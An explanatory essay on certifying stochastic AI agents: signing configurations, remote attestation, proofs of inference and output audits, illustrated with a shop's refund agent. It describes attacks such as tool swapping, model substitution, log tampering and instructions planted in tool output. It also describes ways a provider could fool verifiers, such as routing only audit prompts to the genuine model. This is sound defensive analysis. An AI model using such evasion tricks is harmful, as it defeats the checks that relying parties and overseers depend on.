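# What a behavioral certificate for a stochastic AI agent can honestly attest

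## What a certificate for an AI agent is, and why agents are hard to certify

An AI agent is software in which a language model's output triggers actions, such as a database query, an email or a payment. A behavioral certificate is a signed statement about an agent's conduct. It is meant for relying parties, such as customers, insurers and platforms that admit outside agents, who did not build the agent and will not be watching when it acts. Companies already sell such certificates, for example under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The idea comes from product certification, where a laboratory examines a few kettles and the certificate covers the whole production line. This approach works poorly for agents because the same agent can handle a request correctly one day and wrongly the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

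### What counts as the agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a large pretrained model inside a loop. In each round, the software assembles a text from the standing instructions, the conversation so far, stored memory and the list of available tools. The model produces an output, the software parses it into an action, a tool carries out the action, and the software adds the result to the text for the next round. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, formally defines an agent as a tuple of prompt, tools, model and orchestration logic (the control flow that selects tools and links the steps). The model's version and sampling settings count as part of the model.

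A certificate should also specify the agent's memory and permissions. A model that can pay refunds carries very different risks from the same model when it can only recommend them, even if their outputs match word for word. The certified configuration consists of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, memory settings and sampling settings. If the operator changes any of these, the certificate no longer covers the running agent.

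Suppose an online shop has a refund agent that handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. It can look up orders, pass a case to a human, and refund up to $200 at a time. The shop's written policy allows a refund when a customer returns an unused item within 30 days of delivery or when the item arrived damaged. It forbids refunds on gift cards and second refunds on the same item.

A certificate would bound how often a failure event occurs, and here the failure event is a refund that the written policy forbids. A $150 refund on a gift card is therefore a failure, even though it is under the $200 limit. A rude reply or a wrongly refused refund is not a failure in this sense. The shop may care about both, but each would need its own definition and count. If one conversation in 1,000 ends in a forbidden refund, the shop makes 1,000 such refunds a year and loses up to $200,000.

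### What the issuer signs

A certificate has five parts: a subject, a claim about the subject, the evidence for the claim, an issuer responsible for the wording, and a period of validity. For the refund agent, the subject is the certified configuration, and the party relying on the certificate might be the company that processes the shop's payments. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a format for digital credentials from the web standards body W3C, has much the same parts and adds a cryptographic proof, usually a digital signature.

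The signature lets anyone check who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Sporny and colleagues state that a successful check does not mean the claims are true, and they leave it to the relying party to decide which issuers to trust on which subjects.

Attestation goes further. In the vocabulary of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on terms for testing and certification, an attestation is the issue of a statement that someone has demonstrated that the subject meets specified requirements. Behind it stand an examination, a review of the results and a decision. When the provider of the product makes the attestation, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. The word certification applies only when the attesting body is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A consultant who audits the refund agent under the vendor's control still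 produces a first-party result. In everyday speech people call all of these certificates, so the issuer's name and its relation to the vendor belong on the document. (Security engineers use "remote attestation" for something else again: a signed report from trusted hardware about which software a distant machine has loaded.)

The same standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A test report on the refund agent can be verified, but the payment company wants to know how the agent will handle next year's refunds, and under the standard a claim about that can only be confirmed as plausible.

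### Why the same request can end differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. With raw scores z and a setting called temperature, T, the probability of token i is

exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy support agent with four possible next steps, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

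| Next step | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, this agent denies the request outright about 2% of the time. Halving the temperature cuts that to about 0.08%, but an agent that faced the same choice a million times would still turn away roughly 800 customers. A stray token also matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, where it may only change the phrasing. It can make the agent call a different tool, and the different result then affects every later step.

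The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic algorithm, so an operator who fixes its starting seed and everything else can repeat a run exactly. Alternatively, the operator can set the temperature to zero, which makes most software take the top-scoring token every time. On an ordinary server, neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero guarantees identical runs.

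Part of the reason is that computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The computer returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1.

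The company attributed the variation mainly to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on traffic at that moment. The low-level routines (kernels) split up their sums differently for small and large batches, so a customer's message gets very slightly different scores depending on who else is using the server. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference is enough to change which one ranks higher. Engineers often blamed the changing order of addition on graphics chips, whose parallel cores finish at unpredictable moments, but when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, it got identical results every time.

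Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City", both of which are correct. The experiment shows how easily wording can diverge between runs, but it did not measure how often such a divergence would turn a proper refund into a forbidden one.

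With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels are slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 (a 61.5% slowdown) after the company improved one of the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used open-source server program, reported a lower average slowdown of 34.35%. LMSYS also added a seed for each request, which makes output repeatable even at temperatures above zero, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a worse case on a shared server, where throughput fell by 56% when a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower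 kernels.

Caching, in which a server reuses stored computation for the opening of a prompt it has already processed, is another source of variation besides batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines caching in experiments that sent each request alone, so other users' traffic could not affect the results. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. An issuer who lists the model and the temperature but not the serving software therefore omits something that can change the result.

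If the shop makes its agent fully deterministic anyway, an investigator can replay a disputed conversation and get the same output, provided the shop also logged what the tools returned. But determinism does not lower the agent's failure rate. Customers still write different messages, and an agent that wrongly grants a refund in response to one message will do so every time it receives that message.

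An agent's success on the same task can also vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, five times on every task. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, although the newest models broke rules much less often. The customer-service results cover only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations,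 so they are better evidence of which failures are common than of any exact rate.

### Why a pass in one setting may not carry over

Even without randomness, an agent's behavior would depend on its input. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions in five equivalent ways, much as a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", some models' success rates dropped noticeably. Surprisingly, most models handled deliberately broken tools better than rewording. The refund agent will also face a wave of gift returns in January, messages in Spanish, a returning customer whose stored notes mention an earlier exception, and a long pasted email in which somebody claims to be the store manager.

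No test covers all of that. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that behavioral evaluations reach only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, then tries asking the model how it would behave as a shortcut, which works poorly. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, and models estimated lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

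Existing certification methods are hard to apply to AI agents. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues point out in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* that conventional schemes fix the property and the test procedure in advance, then record a pass or a fail. This approach assumes that someone can specify the system's correct outputs beforehand. It also assumes that the assessor can inspect the system's internals, which is mostly not possible with closed models.

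### What an honest claim requires

A certificate is honest if its claim is true as the relying party will understand it. US consumer law has a similar test. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a seller whose claim has several reasonable meanings is liable if any of them is false. The rule does not cover unreasonable readings. The FTC's example is the belief, held by a few people, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

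Suppose a certificate says, "This agent follows the shop's refund policy." The issuer may mean that the prompt contains the policy, or that the agent passed all 500 test conversations, and both may be true. Most readers will take it to mean that the agent never pays a forbidden refund, which is false if it pays even one such refund in a million conversations. An insurer's actuary might read the sentence more cautiously than a shopper would, but the issuer cannot choose who reads the certificate.

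An accuracy percentage can mislead if it is reported without the conditions it was measured under. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, and the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order forbids Workado to make claims about how well such products work unless the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. An issuer of agent certificates could adopt the same evidence requirement, which would rule out a claim the issuer had no evidence for at signing, even if the claim turned out to be true.

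The claims that someone might sign about an agent fall into four kinds, which call for different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example for the refund agent | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is | The agent consists of this model version, this prompt and these tools | Digital signatures on the files and settings |
| What ran | This configuration handled the conversation at 14:02 on 3 March | Remote attestation from trusted hardware |
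| What it is prevented from doing | No single refund exceeds $200 | A check in the payment software, outside the model |
| How often it fails | At most 1 conversation in 1,000 ends in a forbidden refund, at 95% confidence, for conversations like last quarter's | Tests on a sample of such conversations |

Variation between runs affects only the fourth kind of claim. The payment software rejects a $201 refund whatever the model outputs, and behavior certificates in A2AS, a security framework for agents, also concern limits on what an agent may do. But the first three claims can all be true of an agent that pays out on gift cards every day. Only the fourth covers the shop's failure event, and it holds for a stated mix of conversations at a stated confidence. A seal reading "certified safe AI agent" contains none of these claims, and a shopper who sees it will probably assume it means the fourth,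 with a failure rate of zero.

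## Signing the model and its configuration

Code signing can support a claim about what the agent is, because it lets customers check where a program came from and whether anyone has altered it. A behavioral certificate needs signing too, even though its readers mostly care about how the agent behaves. If a payment company reads that the refund agent pays at most 1 forbidden refund in 1,000 conversations, it must be able to tell which prompt and tools that figure applies to.

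### How code signing works

The signer holds a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signer's signatures. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, the signer usually sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a document linking that identity to the key. Engineers also call this document a certificate, but a signing certificate (the term used here) makes no claim about any program.

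To sign a program, the signer first computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A common hash function, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. The signer then signs the hash with the private key and ships the signature and the signing certificate with the program. The customer's computer recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. It also checks that the signing certificate leads back, through a chain of authorities, to one it already trusts.

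All of this works only if nobody can construct two different files with the same hash. The Flame malware of 2012 exploited such a collision in MD5, an older hash function, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Microsoft deprecated MD5 certificates the following year.

Signing certificates expire, but people go on installing old programs. A timestamp authority therefore records when each signature was made, so that a signature made while the certificate was valid still counts after the certificate expires. Zhao and colleagues point out that this also lets signed malware keep passing the check indefinitely unless the certificate authority revokes the signing certificate. To revoke it, the certificate authority publishes a date, and signatures made after that date become invalid. If that date is too late,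 malware signed before it keeps a valid signature.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, adds a public log. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the developer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a short-lived signing certificate. The developer's software creates a private key in memory, signs the file, and stores the signature and certificate in the public log, where nobody can later change or remove them. The log's timestamp shows that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. The private key is never written to disk, so a thief has little to steal later. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can still obtain a genuine signing certificate. The developer can find the unfamiliar entry in the log, but Sigstore leaves it to users to check for one.

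### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing, and that the signer held a key that an authority had linked to a particular name. It does not show that the program behaves well. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code as a threat to signing systems, and some criminals do it as a business.

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their files. The group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass the identity checks of Microsoft's own signing service. It obtained genuine certificates, each valid for 72 hours. One customer had the group sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams, then bought advertisements that sent people searching for Teams to fraudulent download pages. The installers opened a backdoor on victims'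 computers, and in some cases ransomware followed. Microsoft has revoked more than 1,000 of the group's certificates.

The names on these signatures were probably false, so the identity check had failed too. But if a company had signed the same installer under its own name, the check on the victim's computer would have given the same result.

The problem is widespread. Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files. Most of the signatures on about 1.3 million of them were invalid, often because an attacker had copied them from other software, and Windows warns users about invalid signatures. But about 1.9 million files used certificates from public authorities. Most of these were unwanted programs such as adware, but about 228,000 were malware. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates behind the malicious files.

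### Signing a model

A model consists of several files. Under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) specification, a publisher signs them all at once by signing a manifest, which is a list of the files with the hash of each. If each file were signed separately, users would have to fetch and check several signatures, and might end up with files that don't belong together. The manifest can include the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), configuration files, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

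To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. Any mismatch fails the check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends doing this right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used this format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog.

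The format works with ordinary signing certificates and with Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training software itself request the short-lived certificate, so that the signature can identify the job that produced the model. The public log also makes it harder for a rogue employee to release another model under the company's name.

CoSAI also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. Anyone with the files can check a hash by recomputing it, but the signature on a benchmark score shows only who reported the score and for which model. CoSAI states that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a signed claim turns out to be false, the user's remedy is to trust that signer less in future. The refund agent's failure rate would be such a claim.

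### What else an agent's manifest needs

An agent's manifest should cover the weights and the rest of the certified configuration, including the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the sampling settings and, where the operator knows it, the serving software. An operator that runs everything on its own machines can hash all of these, but many parts of a typical agent are outside the operator's control.

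A shop that rents a model over the internet never sees the weights. It can record the provider's version name, but the provider could change the weights and keep the name. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) lists a similar threat, in which a provider silently swaps in a weaker model to save money. Sharif proposes that the provider sign the weights, each deployment and each output, with every record containing the hash of the one before it. A customer could then trace an answer back to a particular set of weights. According to Sharif, no production system signed individual outputs in this way as of March 2026. Even with these signatures, the customer would have to trust the provider's claim about what was running, unless remote attestation supported it.

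Long-term memory is hard to hash because it keeps changing. If the agent saves a note after every conversation, a hash of its notes is out of date after the first customer. The issuer can hash the settings that determine what the agent may store and for how long, but not the notes that will be there next month. The shop can hash some retrieved documents, such as its own help pages, and sign again whenever it edits them, but it cannot hash an email that a customer will paste in tomorrow.

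Remote tools run on another company's servers. The shop can hash a tool's published description, which gives its name, version and expected inputs. The other company can still rewrite the code behind that description without telling anyone.

### A certificate that lapses when the tools change

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, starts from the observation that agents now pick up new tools while they run, and that their credentials stay valid when they do. Zhou's certificate extends X.509, the format that websites use for their certificates. It names the model and its version, and it includes one hash over the whole tool list:

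H = SHA-256(canonical({(id_i, version_i, h_i, P_i)}))

For each tool i, h_i is the hash of the source code, or of the public description if the source is closed, and P_i is the tool's permissions. "Canonical" means the software always writes the list in the same order and format, so the same tools give the same hash. When the agent requests access, a verifier recomputes H from the agent's current tools and refuses unless the result equals the hash in the certificate. If an agent certified with a code generator and a test runner adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its certificate stops working until a person or organization authorizes the new list.

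Zhou defines 12 attacks, including adding a tool, replacing a tool's code under the same name, substituting the model, giving a sub-agent more authority than its parent has, altering the logs, and planting instructions in a tool's output. Zhou staged seven attacks against a live system of five agents that called Claude models, and the defenses caught all seven. The certificate checks caught five, and catching the other two required the rest of Zhou's system, which keeps a tamper-evident log and can replay the model on recorded inputs. There were no false alarms in 90 clean runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute.

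The seven live attacks are a limited test because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defense. Another set of nine attacks, which overlaps with those seven, ran only as unit tests, and Zhou notes that these check the algorithms and not their resistance to real attackers. The system does not stop an attack that plants instructions in a tool's output, though its log helps an investigator trace the damage afterwards. The live test of model substitution is also limited. The agent's certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5, so the verifier only had to detect that the names differed. That check would miss a provider who changed the weights but kept the name.

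Zhou assumes that attackers cannot break the cryptography and cannot compromise the authorities, people and organizations that issue the certificates. The verifier also needs a truthful list of the agent's current tools, since an old list would still produce the old hash. The formula omits the system prompt, and Zhou deliberately leaves memory out so that the certificate does not lapse with every conversation. Some tools also make the hash less informative. If an agent can run arbitrary code, the tool list records that ability but not what code the agent will write.

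To reduce re-signing, Zhou suggests entries that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a web search tool, but these would miss some of the unannounced changes that the hash is meant to catch. Re-signing takes little computing time anyway. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds. For a behavioral certificate, most of the work would be repeating the tests, because the old failure rate was measured with the old tools.

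### Internet drafts for agent identity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets standards for the internet's protocols. These start as drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless somebody updates them. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard identity certificate for agents. The certificate would contain the owner's name, the platform that manages the agent, a list of capabilities such as "read_data" and "pay", and a trust level from 0 to 4. It could also include the address of a kill switch.

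The refund agent would need trust level 3, which covers payments. This level records that the owner has authorized payments, but it involves no test of how well the agent handles refunds. The certificate also contains no hash of the model, the prompt or the tools, so the shop could replace the model overnight and the certificate would remain valid until it expired, up to 365 days after issue under Sharif's recommendation. A relying party should also check the capability list, because if it is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent. Sharif advises against leaving it empty in production.

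Sharif intends the proposal to become a standard, but the IETF lists the July 2026 version as an individual draft outside any of its publication streams. It expires on January 26, 2027 unless Sharif renews it. Sharif's draft on signing models and outputs expired on October 2, 2026. An issuer can truthfully say that a certificate follows a specific version of one of these drafts, but not that it complies with an IETF standard.

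### The refund agent's manifest

Suppose the shop rents its model, runs the rest of the agent itself, and uses a refund tool hosted by the payment company. Its manifest might look like this:

| Part | What the manifest records | What can change without a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's name and version name | The weights and the serving software |
| System prompt, including the refund policy | Hash of the text | Nothing in the text |
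| Order lookup and handover to a human | Hash of the shop's source code | The order records |
| Refund tool | Hash of the published description | The code on the payment company's servers |
| Permissions | Hash of the file that sets the $200 limit | Whether the payment software applies the limit |
| Memory settings | Hash of the settings file | The stored notes |
| Sampling settings | Hash of the settings file | The random draws |
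| Help pages | Hash of each page | Anything that customers paste in |

The shop signs the manifest and gets a timestamp for the signature. The issuer of the behavioral certificate then includes the manifest's hash in the certificate's subject, so the payment company can tell which configuration the issuer tested.

In November, an employee changes "30 days" to "60 days" in the prompt to allow for holiday returns. The prompt's hash no longer matches the manifest, so the next verification fails. The manifest's signature is still genuine, but the manifest no longer describes the running agent. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would have the same effect, even if it never changed a refund.

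Now suppose the employee leaves the prompt alone, but the model provider retrains the model and keeps the version name. Every hash still matches and the signature passes, but the agent is now more likely to refund gift cards. Forbidden refunds rise from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 3 in 1,000, which triples the shop's possible loss to $600,000 a year.

The issuer cannot close this gap with a better signature, but it can disclose the gap by marking each entry as a hash of the contents, a hash of a description, or only a name. A payment company that reads "model: name only" will know that it is relying on the provider not to change the weights.

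## Proving which agent actually ran

The payment company can check every hash in the refund agent's manifest and still not know what answered a customer at 14:02 on 3 March. Whoever runs the server could keep the signed files on disk and send the customer's messages to a cheaper model. To rule that out, the issuer needs evidence about the running machine or the replies.

### Remote attestation, step by step

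Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines the roles. The machine under examination is the Attester, and its signed report is the Evidence. A Verifier appraises the Evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the result. For the refund agent, the steps would be:

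1. As the protected machine starts, it hashes the software it loads and stores the hashes, or measurements, where that software cannot overwrite them.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and records the time.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the hardware. An old report would contain a different nonce, so nobody can pass it off as new.
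4. The verifier checks the signature, using the chip maker's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip (an Endorsement).
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of the approved software. The certificate's issuer could supply these from the manifest.
6. The verifier sends its result to the payment company, which decides whether to accept refunds from this agent.

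The verifier is a separate role because the Evidence can be complex. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise the Evidence.

These steps show that some machine loaded the right software, but a dishonest provider could use that machine for the verifier and another for customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by having the software inside the TEE generate a new key pair. The chip includes the public key in its signed report, and customers encrypt their messages with that key, so only the attested machine can read them. Each reply comes with another signed statement containing hashes of the weights, the customer's message and the reply.

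Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from such hardware, explains that attestation measures the machine's state at launch. Model weights are often too large for the launch image and are loaded later, so Tinfoil publishes a separate commitment to the weights, ties it to the server, and lets customers check it on every request. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running software may still change its behavior without changing the launch measurements.

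### Confidential GPUs and reports about agents

A TEE on an ordinary processor does not cover the graphics chips (GPUs) that run large models. Some newer GPUs, starting with Nvidia's H100, have their own confidential mode. The GPU signs a report on its firmware with its own key, and software in the processor's TEE checks the report before sending weights or messages to the GPU over an encrypted link. A white paper by the security company Irregular and Anthropic proposes using confidential computing to protect model weights and users' data.

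Without a confidential GPU, protection can be expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

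The refund agent would need at least two reports, because the shop runs the prompt and tools while the provider runs the model. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a standard format for combining them. A report can contain other reports, each signed by a different owner. The hardware's report contains the TEE's, which contains the agent's, which contains one for each model. The layer underneath measures the model, so the agent does not attest to itself. The claims include hashes of the weights and of the policy on inputs, the data retention period, and the addresses the agent may call.

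Messous's draft mentions prompts and tools only as possible future additions. For a closed model behind an API, the draft recommends an identifier that the verifier can match against the provider's endorsement, so the payment company again has to rely on the provider's word. The format also has fields for the training data, which a chip cannot measure when it loads the finished weights. The draft's security considerations section is empty, and this version expired on August 27, 2026.

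### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of trusted hardware, in some cases with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks through side channels (such as timing) and attacks that make two memory addresses point to the same place. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the H100's declared threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

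The company that owns the machine is often the one the relying party wants to check, and it has unlimited physical access. If it extracts a signing key, it can produce valid reports for software that never ran, and the verifier cannot tell them from genuine ones. Song (2026) raises the objection in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels.

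An attested claim is therefore conditional, and the certificate should name the chip, the firmware version and the company with physical access. When researchers publish a new attack, the verifier can stop accepting the affected versions, but it cannot establish whether somebody used the attack before it was published. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on several vendors' hardware, so that each relying party can choose which report to trust. But this would put the weights on every machine, and one broken TEE would be enough to leak them.

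### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them as a hash would. For each reply, it computes a proof that those weights produce this output from this input. The proof system turns the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and checks at random points catch a false value with near certainty. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

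Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes what FlashProve checks. By default, a proof checks a single token, the model's top choice after a text of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete.

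Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random draws and the point where it stops. For Qwen2.5-32B and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, producing the proof took one GPU 92.5 seconds, 50 times as long as generating the reply, and cost 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. If each of the refund agent's million conversations were one request of that size, proofs would cost $64,000 a year and occupy three GPUs full-time. An agent usually makes several requests per conversation, so the actual cost would be higher.

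*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method and not the Llama model, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token and about 21 seconds to verify it. Under the rival method, the server does no extra work. The customer's computer checks the server's matrix multiplications as they happen, and has to store 3.3 GB of data for a model of about 400 GB.

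Both FlashProve and Sable replace the floating-point model with a version that computes in whole numbers. On a standard test text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's top token at only 86.3% of positions. The proof describes what customers get only if the provider serves the whole-number version, which is a different certified configuration with its own failure rate. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends the system for open models.

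Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the model in floating point and proves a random sample of the computation, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering this threshold to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even a tenth would be too loose for the refund agent. If the instruction to pay takes up 20 tokens of a 300-token reply, a provider could rewrite the whole instruction and stay below the threshold. Song says the system does not guard against small changes to the output.

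### Re-running a sample

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again and compare. Because identical inputs can give different outputs, the auditor has to separate harmless rounding from a changed model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this by sharing the seed of the random number generator. Many servers sample by adding a random number g to each token's raw score z and picking the token with the largest total,

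z_i + T · g_i

where T is the temperature. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers, and only the scores can differ.

The toy support agent from earlier scores looking up the order at 2.5 and escalating the case at 1.35. If the seed adds 0.2 to the lookup, 1.6 to escalation, and low numbers to the other options, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.70 and 2.95, so the agent should escalate. If the provider's record shows a lookup, the gap between the two totals is 0.25. Rounding changes the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so an average gap well above the usual level points to a different model or setting.

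Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The test detected 4-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the models.

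For the larger batches, the result applies to the whole batch, so it cannot show which model handled a particular conversation. If a provider sends 1 conversation in 100 to another model, an auditor also needs to sample about 300 conversations at random for a 95% chance of including at least one that the other model handled.

The auditor needs the weights, the seeds and the sampling code, so a company that rents a closed model cannot run this check itself. Testing at temperature zero removes the need for seeds, but a provider could then serve the right model only to temperature-zero requests and a different model to the rest.

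A provider can make replay more sensitive by sending a compressed record of the model's internal activations. *TOPLOC* uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. With a similar record, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But these records show only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could write any reply, run the right model over it and send a valid record.

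*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia GPU, without the slower kernels that make a server deterministic. The provider has to report the hardware and software conditions that affect rounding. The auditor can then count a single mismatch as a failure, without needing a statistical threshold.

### Testing the text alone

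A customer with no access to the provider's systems can still test whether an API's replies look like the named model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) frames this as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor assumes the provider is honest until the replies make that implausible. This is difficult because honest providers also differ in temperature, repetition penalties and hidden default prompts.

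*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for such differences. The auditor runs a copy of the named model and scores how unlikely each reply is under that copy, compared with the model's typical output. The auditor then fits a single temperature to the whole batch, which absorbs most of the honest variation, and counts the replies that are still very unlikely. The threshold for that count comes from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

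On 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At that rate, an honest provider audited monthly would fail nearly once a year on average. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, an audit of 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges. An adapted version of an earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the 10% substitutions when its threshold was set to allow for the same honest configurations.

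One substitute, the previous release of the same model served from the developer's own platform, almost always went undetected. With ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected it at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. For the refund agent, a 25% rate would mean 250,000 conversations a year with the wrong model.

API-TAIL requires the weights of the named model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing the API with a deployment that the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own, using at most a few hundred output tokens. A provider that recognizes the audit prompts can send only those prompts to the genuine model.

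| Method | What a pass supports | Measured cost | What the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
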